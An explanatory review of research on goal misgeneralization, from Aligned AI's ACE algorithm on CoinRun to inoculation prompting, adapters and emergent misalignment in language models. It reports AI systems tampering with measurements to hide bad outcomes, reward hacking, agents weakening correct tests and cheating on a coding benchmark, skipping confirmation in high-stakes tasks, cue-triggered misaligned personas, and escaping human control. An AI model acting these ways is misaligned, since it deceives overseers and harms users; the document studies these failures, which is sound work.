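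Another useful control would have been an agent that spent the same 100,000 extra steps in the new levels with a reward for reaching the end. This would have separated the effect of the new goal from the effect of practice. Practice probably explains little, since 100,000 steps is 0.05% of the standard agent's training. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

The claim that ACE uses no new reward information in the new levels is strictly true only of the prudent version. In the full version, a human makes a choice by answering just one question, but that choice is information about the reward and accounts for half of the gain over the standard agent.

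The experiment's larger concession was giving the agent access to the new levels. The agent formed its two interpretations from 50 of them and then practised on more, so the experiment tested domain adaptation rather than domain generalization. In CoinRun, rewarding the coin in a 2% share of such levels already helps a lot, so ACE would be more valuable where new situations are easy to observe but hard to label.

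The scores can't be compared with those of the original CoinRun study either. *CoinRun* notes that its figures differ considerably from the earlier ones. It reports that an author of the original study confirmed using a different baseline but considered the new scoring reasonable. Other researchers also couldn't check how ACE arrived at its two candidates, because the paper calls the algorithm proprietary and doesn't describe it.

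### The company's claims and the reaction

The company's press release, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, claimed much more than the data supported. It called Aligned AI the first to surpass the CoinRun benchmark, and quoted Gorman as calling the result "a seismic shift for countless industries", including robotics and self-driving cars. But the experiment compared ACE only with agents the team had built, on a scale that earlier work hadn't used. The paper's more modest conclusion calls success in one test environment "a good start", though it still suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution.

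In September 2023, Kahn (2023) wrote in *Fortune*'s *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that the result was an achievement "if it holds up in real-world testing". Armstrong told Kahn that the agent made good progress with even half of the 50 levels, and that the aim was for a system to find the right goal the first time it encountered something new. He also argued that ACE could make AI systems easier to interpret, since developers could see what a system takes its objective to be.

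Kahn's article says ACE tests which of its two objectives better explains the new data. But in the published experiment, a person chose between them, because unrewarded levels can't show which goal the designer wanted. The paper says agents will eventually make the choice themselves, and leaves this to later work.

### How the published algorithm works

A version of the algorithm became public two years later, when Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) described it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It works on classifiers with two possible labels and, in the experiments, trains two heads. Heads trained on the same labelled data usually differ slightly. ACE looks for the unlabelled cases on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases alone. With two heads, it minimizes:

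> (error of both heads on the labelled data) + Σ λ₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ · (average of −log p₁(a) − log p₂(b) over the k unlabelled inputs most likely to get label a from head 1 and label b from head 2)

The sum covers the two ways the heads can disagree, (a, b) = (0, 1) and (1, 0). Here p₁ and p₂ are the heads' probabilities, and the λs set the weight of each kind of disagreement.

Suppose that for a picture of a cow on sand, head 1 assigns a 40% probability to "cow" and head 2 assigns 70%. The probability that head 1 predicts "camel" and head 2 predicts "cow" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. For a cow on grass, where both heads assign 90% to "cow", it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. ACE selects the first picture before the second, then pushes head 1 towards "camel" and head 2 towards "cow" on it. If ACE never selects the second picture, both heads can keep classifying it as a cow, whereas D-BAT would penalize them for agreeing.

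The designer sets k by choosing a lower bound on the mix rate. In the image experiments, ACE processed 64 unlabelled pictures at a time. With a bound of 0.5, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, it selects 16 pictures for each, and with a bound of 0.1, it selects 3 for each. During training, the bound rises gradually from zero to its final value.

A lower bound is easier to supply than an exact mix rate. If the intended concept and the proxy disagree on 30% of the pictures, a bound of 10% requires fewer disagreements than exist, so a pair of heads that has learned the two concepts perfectly can have zero loss. A bound of 50% penalizes this correct pair because it requires the heads to disagree on some pictures where the concepts agree. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair attains the lowest possible loss if and only if the bound for each kind of disagreement is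 no higher than its true rate. DivDis and D-BAT each give the correct pair the lowest possible loss at only one particular mix rate.

This is a weak guarantee, because incorrect pairs may also have zero loss. The paper points out that even ordinary training meets the standard trivially.

ACE also trains its heads to give confident answers, to keep them from learning blends of two concepts. If the boundary between a head's two answers runs through a dense cluster of similar pictures, the head will be unsure about many of them, so this training pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters. This helps only if human concepts also divide the data at those gaps, which Daniels and colleagues assume.

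### Choosing settings without new labels

ACE partly answers Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's objection that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Daniels and colleagues choose most of the settings by the total loss on held-back labelled and unlabelled data, which requires no labels from the new distribution. For ACE, this total loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. But models with a lower loss on the labelled data alone tended to do worse on the test.

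The lower bound has to be chosen by a separate procedure. In theory, raising the bound should leave the held-back loss roughly unchanged until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, at which point the loss gets worse. A designer can therefore train with many bounds and keep the highest one that doesn't raise the loss much. The signal was very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones. But the researchers knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose how large a rise to allow, so their cutoff may not suit other data.

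### Results at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with complete correlations: a two-dimensional toy problem, two sets of joined pictures, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1 and measured how well the two heads learned both concepts. They used test labels to match heads to concepts, so the scores don't reflect mistakes a designer might make in choosing between the heads.

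With a bound of 0.1, ACE outperformed every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its performance fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had also found. ACE is therefore less limited to a single mix rate than the other methods, but a designer who expects few conflicting cases needs a different bound from one who expects many.

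The comparison may understate how well D-BAT can perform. Its creators had found that small weights on disagreement, between 0.0001 and 0.01, were effective. Choosing the weight without test labels gave values of 0.1 or more on five of the six datasets. This way of choosing is fair if no such labels are available, but the results then reflect the difficulty of tuning D-BAT as well as the quality of its loss.

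They also tried the ordinary version of Waterbirds, whose training data includes some exceptions to the link between bird and background. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Type of bird, average | Type of bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
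| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

ACE's lead over DivDis on birds is within the variation between runs. Its lead on backgrounds is much larger, so its second head learned a cleaner version of the proxy. This could help a person choose between the heads, because a head that has learned a recognizable concept is easier to reject than one that has learned a blend of concepts.

### Detecting tampered measurements

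The same paper applies ACE to *measurement tampering*, a problem closer to AI safety. An AI system acts, and several measurements indicate whether the outcome was good, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The measurements are accurate in trusted cases, but in untrusted cases the system may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. The task is to distinguish real successes from fake ones.

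In the trusted cases, "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Unlike in CoinRun, they can disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, because the system never tampers when the outcome is already good. ACE therefore looks only for those cases. The intended head can also be identified without any labels, since it is the one that outputs "bad" when the two heads disagree.

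Daniels and colleagues used small language models on two datasets, one about the diamond and one made of generated stories. They scored each method by how well it ranked real successes above fake ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The best method, which looks for cases where the measurements contradict one another, scored 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the diamond task. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the best method but much higher than the two simple baselines, and it beat DivDis on both datasets.

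ACE didn't use contradictions between measurements, so it might still work against a system that tampers with all of them consistently. The researchers suggest this but didn't test it. They also set the bound at 0.1 when about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes, and a designer might not know that percentage in practice.

### What the published version leaves open

Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations. One is that ACE is sensitive to the lower bound, and finding a good value takes many training runs. Setting separate bounds for the two kinds of disagreement worked better on balanced datasets, while a combined bound worked better on unbalanced ones, so the designer also needs to know roughly how balanced the data is.

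The other limitation is that two heads can fit the labelled data and disagree over an unrelated feature, without either learning the intended concept. In CoinRun, two reward functions might differ over the background or a monster's position, and neither would correspond to the coin. Showing a person one image for each function might not reveal this, because an image of the agent touching a coin also contains many other things.

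The 2025 paper didn't test agents, so it doesn't explain the CoinRun result. Low mix rates would probably matter there. The agent saved up to 2,500 time steps from its 50 levels, and in most of those steps it would have been neither touching a coin nor standing at the end. If the two goals diverged in only one step per level, the mix rate would be 2%, far below the 10% at which Daniels and colleagues began their tests. The 2023 version may have handled the images differently.

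### Products, independent tests and the company's later history

Most of the products Aligned AI announced were for language models. Its press release lists faAIr, which measures gender bias in these models, and EquitAI, which makes them produce text without it. The two won a prize from the technology festival CogX in September 2023. The company had also released an open-source program that detects prompts meant to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards. Gorman told Kahn that ACE could be useful for robots and for moderating online content, and that it had done well on a test of detecting toxic language. Neither the press release nor the article names a paying customer. Kahn reported that the company had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million.

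A search found no test of ACE by researchers without ties to Aligned AI, and no replication of the CoinRun experiment. The 2025 paper comes closest to an outside check. Its first author is at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but Armstrong and Gorman are co-authors and the company paid for part of the work.

The company's status in 2026 is unclear. Companies House listed it as active in spring 2024, and Daniels and colleagues still listed it as Armstrong's and Gorman's affiliation in 2025. A patent on ACE was pending at that time. The search found no later filing, product or result.

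## Do the remedies carry over to language models?

Developers can now train a language model on flawed data while suppressing a specific unwanted behavior, at least on ordinary tests. Most of the methods need a description or examples of the behavior in advance. Behavior that seems to be gone can also return when a prompt resembles the training data.

### One dataset, two traits

The problem arises in *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths questions so that every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals in general conversation too. A developer who wanted only the capitals could not have conveyed that through this data, because the two traits always occurred together.

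This resembles a complete correlation, but it isn't quite goal misgeneralization. CoinRun's reward was correct in every level, whereas here the model is directly trained to use Spanish. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) provide a closer match in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct solution to a maths problem and the assistant praises the user and confirms it. "Confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user says" fit this data equally well, and the fine-tuned model also tended to confirm wrong solutions.

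Much of the research concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in other contexts too. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The training data is again at fault, and the misgeneralization lies in how far the bad behavior spreads beyond it. Most of the results below are of this kind, so they are only indirect evidence about agents trained with a correct reward.

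### Asking for the unwanted trait

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out when the model is used. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without that instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. It learned capitals less well than a model trained without inoculation, though a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't have this problem.

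Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model would normally give a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The loss from the choice of language is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the model a good deal to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the loss is about 0.01 and there is almost nothing left to learn about Spanish. The loss from the capitals stays high, so the model still learns those. In line with this, instructions that described the unwanted trait worked in their tests, while a similar-looking one that didn't mention it failed.

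Training diversity gives a model evidence against the proxy, while inoculation leaves the evidence unchanged and removes the reason to learn the proxy. Among the older remedies, inoculation is probably most similar to the proposal in *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* to add information about the domain to each input, since the inoculation instruction marks the training data as a case where a special rule applies.

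Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on a traditional kind of spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this correlation. The researchers told the model during training that reviews mentioning ambience score higher, and the best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse. The correlation had no exceptions in the training data, but it wasn't complete in the strict sense, because the model still had to use the rest of the review to choose between a 3 and a 4. Training therefore still favored learning the intended feature to some degree.

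The designer has to know the shortcut to write the instruction, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who knows that ambience is the problem could also collect reviews that break the link, as in CoinRun, so inoculation is more useful when such data is expensive.

In the maths task, most of the instructions telling the model that the user is correct reduced its agreement with wrong solutions. But the effect was sensitive to wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". A later study, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, rebuilt this task to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led the model to correct the user. Designers want the model to supply the right answer, which is harder than not agreeing with a false claim. The evidence for inoculation is therefore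 weak in the setting closest to goal misgeneralization.

Results on emergent misalignment are stronger. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it in three datasets with the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. In the largest-scale result, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used inoculation in production reinforcement learning. They reported that it cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The models still learned to exploit flaws in the reward, but this led to less misbehaviour of other kinds.

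Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, points out that these results are in tension. General instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts, but fine-tuning on fixed examples needed quite specific instructions. To write specific instructions, the designer has to know how the model will misbehave.

### Methods that act inside the model

Other methods leave the prompts alone and intervene in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a text as it passes through the network. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept:

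> h ← h − QQᵀh

Here h is the vector of activations, and the columns of Q are the unwanted directions, written as orthogonal unit vectors. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first axis, h becomes (0, 4). The model then has to learn the task without the first number. After training, the developer stops removing the unwanted directions.

CAFT resembles an invariance method that discards an unstable feature, but it finds the feature differently. IRM compares training domains, whereas CAFT compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and a person or another model reads example texts to decide which differences represent the unwanted concept. CAFT therefore doesn't need domain labels and can in principle work even when the correlation is complete, but the person or model reading the examples has to recognize the proxy.

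*Preventative steering* does almost the opposite by adding a fixed direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during training. The reason is the same as for inoculation prompting, which includes a request for the trait in the training prompt.

*KL regularization* doesn't represent the unwanted trait at all. It minimizes:

> (error on the fine-tuning data) + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model), measured on neutral data

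The KL divergence measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the original's. The penalty discourages any change outside the task, so it is closer to general regularization than to a remedy that separates two goals.

Riché and colleagues propose a further method, the *inoculation adapter*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. Their method has three steps:

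1. Train one adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the data that shows both traits.
3. Remove the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less toward learning it. Riché and colleagues also tried two *gated* versions. In one, the model learns when and how strongly to apply the first adapter. In the other, the model also turns the second adapter down whenever it turns the first one up.

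### How the methods compare

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine set-ups with models from five families. Each set-up paired a trait to keep, such as answering in French or citing academic sources, with one to suppress, such as flattery, hate speech or emergent misalignment. In one set-up, the training data contained dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was a harmless model that speaks French.

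| Method | What happens to the unwanted trait in training | Average result over the nine set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction asks for it | Among the best of the earlier methods |
| Preventative steering | An added direction supplies it | Among the best of the earlier methods |
| CAFT | The model has to work without it | A worse trade-off than the adapters |
| KL regularization | Nothing specific | Worst of the earlier methods |
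| Inoculation adapter | A temporary adapter supplies it | Strong suppression, but less of the wanted trait kept |
| Adapter with one gate | The same, in varying strength | Kept about as much as steering and suppressed more |
| Adapter with two gates | The same, and the second adapter also varies | Kept about as much as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed about as much as steering |

The three adapter methods offered the best trade-offs on average, but no method was best at both keeping and suppressing. The confidence intervals are wide and the results varied a lot between set-ups, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison favoured the older methods in one way, because Riché and colleagues chose the best of three penalty weights for KL regularization in every set-up and the best of three instructions for inoculation prompting in four set-ups, but used the first adapter they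 trained.

KL regularization's poor result depends on the test's criteria for success. Riché and colleagues wanted both traits to spread beyond the training data, so that a method couldn't succeed by preventing all spread. KL regularization penalizes all change outside the task, so it suppresses the wanted trait too. It might look better to a developer who wants to teach only a narrow skill.

In one set-up, the training answers were in French, but in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". With any of the three adapter methods, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary French words. Inoculation prompting failed here, because an instruction to use the cipher has no effect on a model that can't yet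 do so. It was also among the weakest methods for hate speech, which the original model refused to produce, and for a model not trained to follow instructions.

The adapters succeed here because their first step uses a separate dataset that shows the cipher without French, which supplies the information missing from the main dataset. Riché and colleagues found that this data could come from a quite different source of text, so it is easier to collect than examples of the task itself that separate the two traits. But the designer must still know which trait to isolate, as with the instruction in inoculation prompting.

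### Suppressed traits can return

Part of inoculation's success comes from repeating the same sentence in every training example. The model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, so leaving it out weakens the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven set-ups based on the two original papers. They trained some models with irrelevant facts in place of the inoculation instruction, such as a sentence saying that honey never spoils. In most of the set-ups, at least one irrelevant sentence suppressed some of what the model had learned, and in a few experiments it did as well as real inoculation.

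Their version of the Spanish example also gave a different result. Irrelevant sentences suppressed neither trait, but the inoculation instruction suppressed both instead of just one. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction brought back the wanted trait and some of the unwanted one. Most set-ups showed this pattern. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and one training run per result. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the trait it targets, but comparing it only with ordinary fine-tuning will overstate how selective it is.

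A trait that depends on a cue is also still in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for cues that bring such traits back. Their dataset mixed 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary fine-tuning on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers, but with it the rate was close to 100%. Some models also gave the name when the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

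The leak varies with the instruction. A second instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. The source of the training examples also matters. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation instruction while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the examples, repeating the instruction after training produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no effect. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, which may be part of why inoculation did well at Anthropic. However, the benefit isn't dependable, because the same change barely helped Qwen3-32B.

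Inoculation adapters should leak less, since the developer removes the part that could act as a cue. Riché and colleagues tested this in three set-ups with prompts that negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. Inoculation prompting leaked under all of these. The plain adapter added no new leaks, the one-gate version had a few weak ones, and the two-gate version had several clear ones. An automated search in two of the set-ups also failed to find prompts that brought out more misalignment from the plain adapter or the one-gate version than from the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss such prompts.

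### Does harmless data help?

The nearest equivalent of training diversity is to mix the flawed data with harmless data. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the same questions were connected to the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, while all its suggestions to a user bored on a road trip were harmless.

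In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. These are the shares of misaligned answers, in percent, on questions that had nothing to do with code:

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Questions asked normally | Answer requested as a piece of Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
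| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment when the prompt looked like code. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. All of these models would have passed an ordinary safety test.

These results are consistent with the finding that a few randomly placed coins help a great deal in CoinRun. The added data was varied, but no safe recipe contained fish, so the rule "poison the fish" still fit all the training data, just as "run right" fit all 100,000 layouts in CoinRun. Adding safe fish recipes or secure code would be the equivalent of moving the coin. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test such a mixture, but they did train GPT-4.1 on secure code alone as a control, and it gave almost no misaligned answers.

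Changing the pretraining data seems to help less than hoped. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares an ordinary model with two whose pretraining was meant to make them more aligned. Before inoculation, fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment in all three at nearly the same rate, between 6.6% and 7.3%.

Added data also needs correct answers, and another model increasingly supplies them. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) find that a strong model trained on a weaker teacher's labels gains less over that teacher as the share of exceptions to the shortcut in the new data moves away from the share in the teacher's training data. Making only the new data more diverse could reduce the gain, because the teacher never learned to label the exceptions well. The benchmarks they name are image datasets,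 so this is at most a hint about language models.

### Adding diversity late

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether further training could correct misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared under normal questioning. When the prompt looked like code, they fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that cue but far below the rates for the mixtures. The later training therefore removed most of the misaligned answers, though its data again consisted of general conversations rather than secure code.

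In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one target, then retrained them on a second. The agents were still drawn to the colour and shape of the first. Training on each target lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the rest.

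Brown and Young explain the persistence of old values with a model in which an agent assigns a value to each feature, and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on an object changes the values like this:

> new values = old values + [(T − V) / ‖s‖²] · s

V is the object's current value, T is the value at which training stops, and s lists the object's features, weighted by how readily the network learns each one. Suppose T is 1, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 0.5 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross 0.5 each and doesn't change the values of blue and diamond, because the red cross has neither feature.

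If the first object was a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins. The agent has only the remaining 0.5 to learn, which is split between red and cross. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross, so it values the old shape more than the new one.

This suggests that late training corrects an old goal only if it includes situations where pursuing that goal fails, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved from its usual place. When a maze also contains an unrewarded object, the formula has an extra term that lowers the value of that object's features in proportion to how often the agent still chooses the object. The order of the stages may matter less than the persistence of old values suggests, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full one. A version that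 ignored the first stage did much worse.

This is a toy result from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence. Brown and Young's second stage also taught a new goal instead of adding variety to the old one. Their result fits only loosely with what Dubiński and colleagues found in language models. There, later conversations greatly weakened the bad habit without directly contradicting it, which Brown and Young's simple model wouldn't predict unless the two kinds of data share features.

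## Do the remedies help where deployment cannot be rehearsed in training?

The remedies help less when nobody can rehearse deployment, because most of them need a distinguishing situation beforehand. Researchers could fix CoinRun by moving the coin. A system that runs a company's finances might have a wrong goal that shows only when it gets a real chance to take the money, and its developers can't offer it that chance as an exercise. The objection is roughly this:

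1. The remedies that worked on known cases relied on situations that separate the proxy goal from the intended one, and on someone who could tell which behaviour was right there.
2. For a capable AI system, some of the most important situations are ones that developers can't safely stage, or in which nobody can give the correct reward.
3. Good behaviour in situations that developers can stage doesn't guarantee good behaviour in those they can't.
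4. So success on the known cases is little evidence that the remedies will work where they matter most.

### How much did the successes depend on knowing the proxy?

The claim about known cases is mostly right but slightly too strong, because designers didn't always need to know the proxy. They did need variation in whatever it depended on. The adversaries that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used found the useful maze levels without information about the proxy, once the generator could produce those levels. Galstyan and colleagues' penalty worked on coloured digits because the shortcut changed from one domain to the next.

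Once researchers have described a failure and can measure it, AI agents may be able to fix it without a human researcher. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten common failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' methods improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving the models' abilities, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also held up in a multi-turn behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times as large. These results are encouraging for known failures but provide little evidence about failures that have no benchmark.

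### Which situations are out of reach?

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a genuine chance to go rogue and succeed, for example by escaping human control. Developers can't test how a system responds to such an input without taking that risk, and after a full loss of control they can't try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

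Other situations are harmless but hard to include in training. Nobody can currently observe how a system would behave in a world where someone has cured cancer, and tasks that take months may be too slow to repeat often enough for training. Carlsmith also expects safe inputs to become scarcer as systems improve. A system very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one very good at hacking may be dangerous to run behind ordinary security.

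Developers may also lack the correct reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that they can't train a system on questions that are too difficult for humans to evaluate, so it has to generalize to them from easier ones. Guessing at the reward could make things worse, because a developer who can't recognize a lie may reward it. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question which of these reward errors lead to which bad goals, and a system that has learned to cheat on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

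The size of a temptation may also be hard to reproduce in training. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that trainers can raise the penalty for violations they see, but can't set penalties for stakes that never appear in training. Suppose an agent learns that it loses 10 units of reward for breaking a rule, and it never has more than 3 to gain by doing so. "Never break the rule" and "break it only for a gain above 10" then lead to the same behaviour throughout training. This is another complete correlation, and it ends when the agent can gain 50 by breaking the rule.

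So the second premise seems true, though more so of future systems than present ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

### Does good behaviour carry over from safe to dangerous inputs?

Tests on safe inputs can't guarantee behaviour on dangerous ones, but they can still be evidence about it. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. How much confidence an AI system deserves depends on the reasons to expect its behaviour on safe inputs to carry over to dangerous ones.

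Behaviour that is sensible in one setting can carry over badly to another. Lampinen (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied six frontier models that keep notes about their users between sessions. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, it also skipped confirmation and verification in simulated high-stakes tasks, which the users hadn't meant the permission to cover. These habits came from stored notes rather than training, so the case is only an analogy.

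Carlsmith's plan for making the leap has four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking this behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Study how systems generalize from some safe inputs to others, until developers can justifiably expect instruction-following to carry over to the dangerous inputs the system will actually meet.
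4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those inputs.

Ordinary goal misgeneralization mainly concerns the study of generalization in step 3. Carlsmith gives an example in which this looks easy. Suppose an AI system could do almost any task better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, and its developers train it not to. They have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict whether it will press the button with Dolphins fans, the developers can leave fans of other teams out of training and test whether the training carries over to them. If the system isn't deceiving the developers, they have no special reason to expect Dolphins fans to be different.

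This is leave-one-domain-out validation, with groups of fans as the domains, and it fails in the same way if the new domain is unlike the ones held out. Carlsmith acknowledges that the move from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. Real power might corrupt a system where small amounts don't, or new options might show that its good behaviour was brittle.

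He suggests making the leap smaller by keeping it separate from increases in capability. Developers would improve a system only while it has no dangerous options, then test it again before giving it new options. By analogy, he says it is easier to predict what a person who seems kind and honest would do with a chance to steal your money than what they would do after taking a new drug that raises their intelligence.

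The system also needs to generalize correctly only to the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that the most important motivations are those to reject rogue actions, and that a system could have these without caring about the same long-term outcomes as people do. A system could therefore misunderstand part of its goal and still be safe if it reliably refused to seize control in pursuit of that goal.

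Even so, Carlsmith remains quite concerned that this step could fail. He thinks that a much better understanding of what happens inside AI systems would help, and so would large amounts of research by AI systems that already follow instructions on safe inputs. But some uncertainty about the step may be impossible to remove.

### When better generalization does harm

If training includes no situations that distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learned, a remedy may improve the agent's skills without changing its goal. Ngo and colleagues warn that this can be worse than doing nothing if the goal is wrong. For example, a system that plans repairs for a landlord might have learned a reward that counts complaints instead of faults. With a crude model of the world, the best plan it can find for reducing complaints is to fix the boiler. With a better model, it might find that taking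 down the complaint form is cheaper, which would leave the tenants worse off.

Being unable to rehearse deployment affects some remedies more than others. Placing the coin at random during training teaches the CoinRun agent something about its goal, whereas adding layouts with the coin at the end only improves its skills. A developer who sees only an overall score can't tell these effects apart unless the test includes situations where the intended goal conflicts with the proxy, and those situations are missing here.

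Ngo and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because systems that learn from fewer examples will increasingly work in situations unlike their training. Consistent with this, Lampinen found that notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests led agents to weaken correct tests and increased cheating on the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench. Among Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, the increase was larger for the stronger ones, so greater ability didn't help them recognize when the notes no longer applied.

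### A model of what carries over

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, use an economic model to ask which situations are worth training when only some are available. A trainer picks some situations and prescribes an action in each. The agent starts with a bias, a preference for actions other than the ones the trainer wants. It does as prescribed in trained situations. In the rest, it acts on a new bias that minimizes a weighted average of its loss as judged by the old bias and by the new one. Changing its bias makes the prescribed actions easier to accept, but the agent then acts against its old preferences elsewhere.

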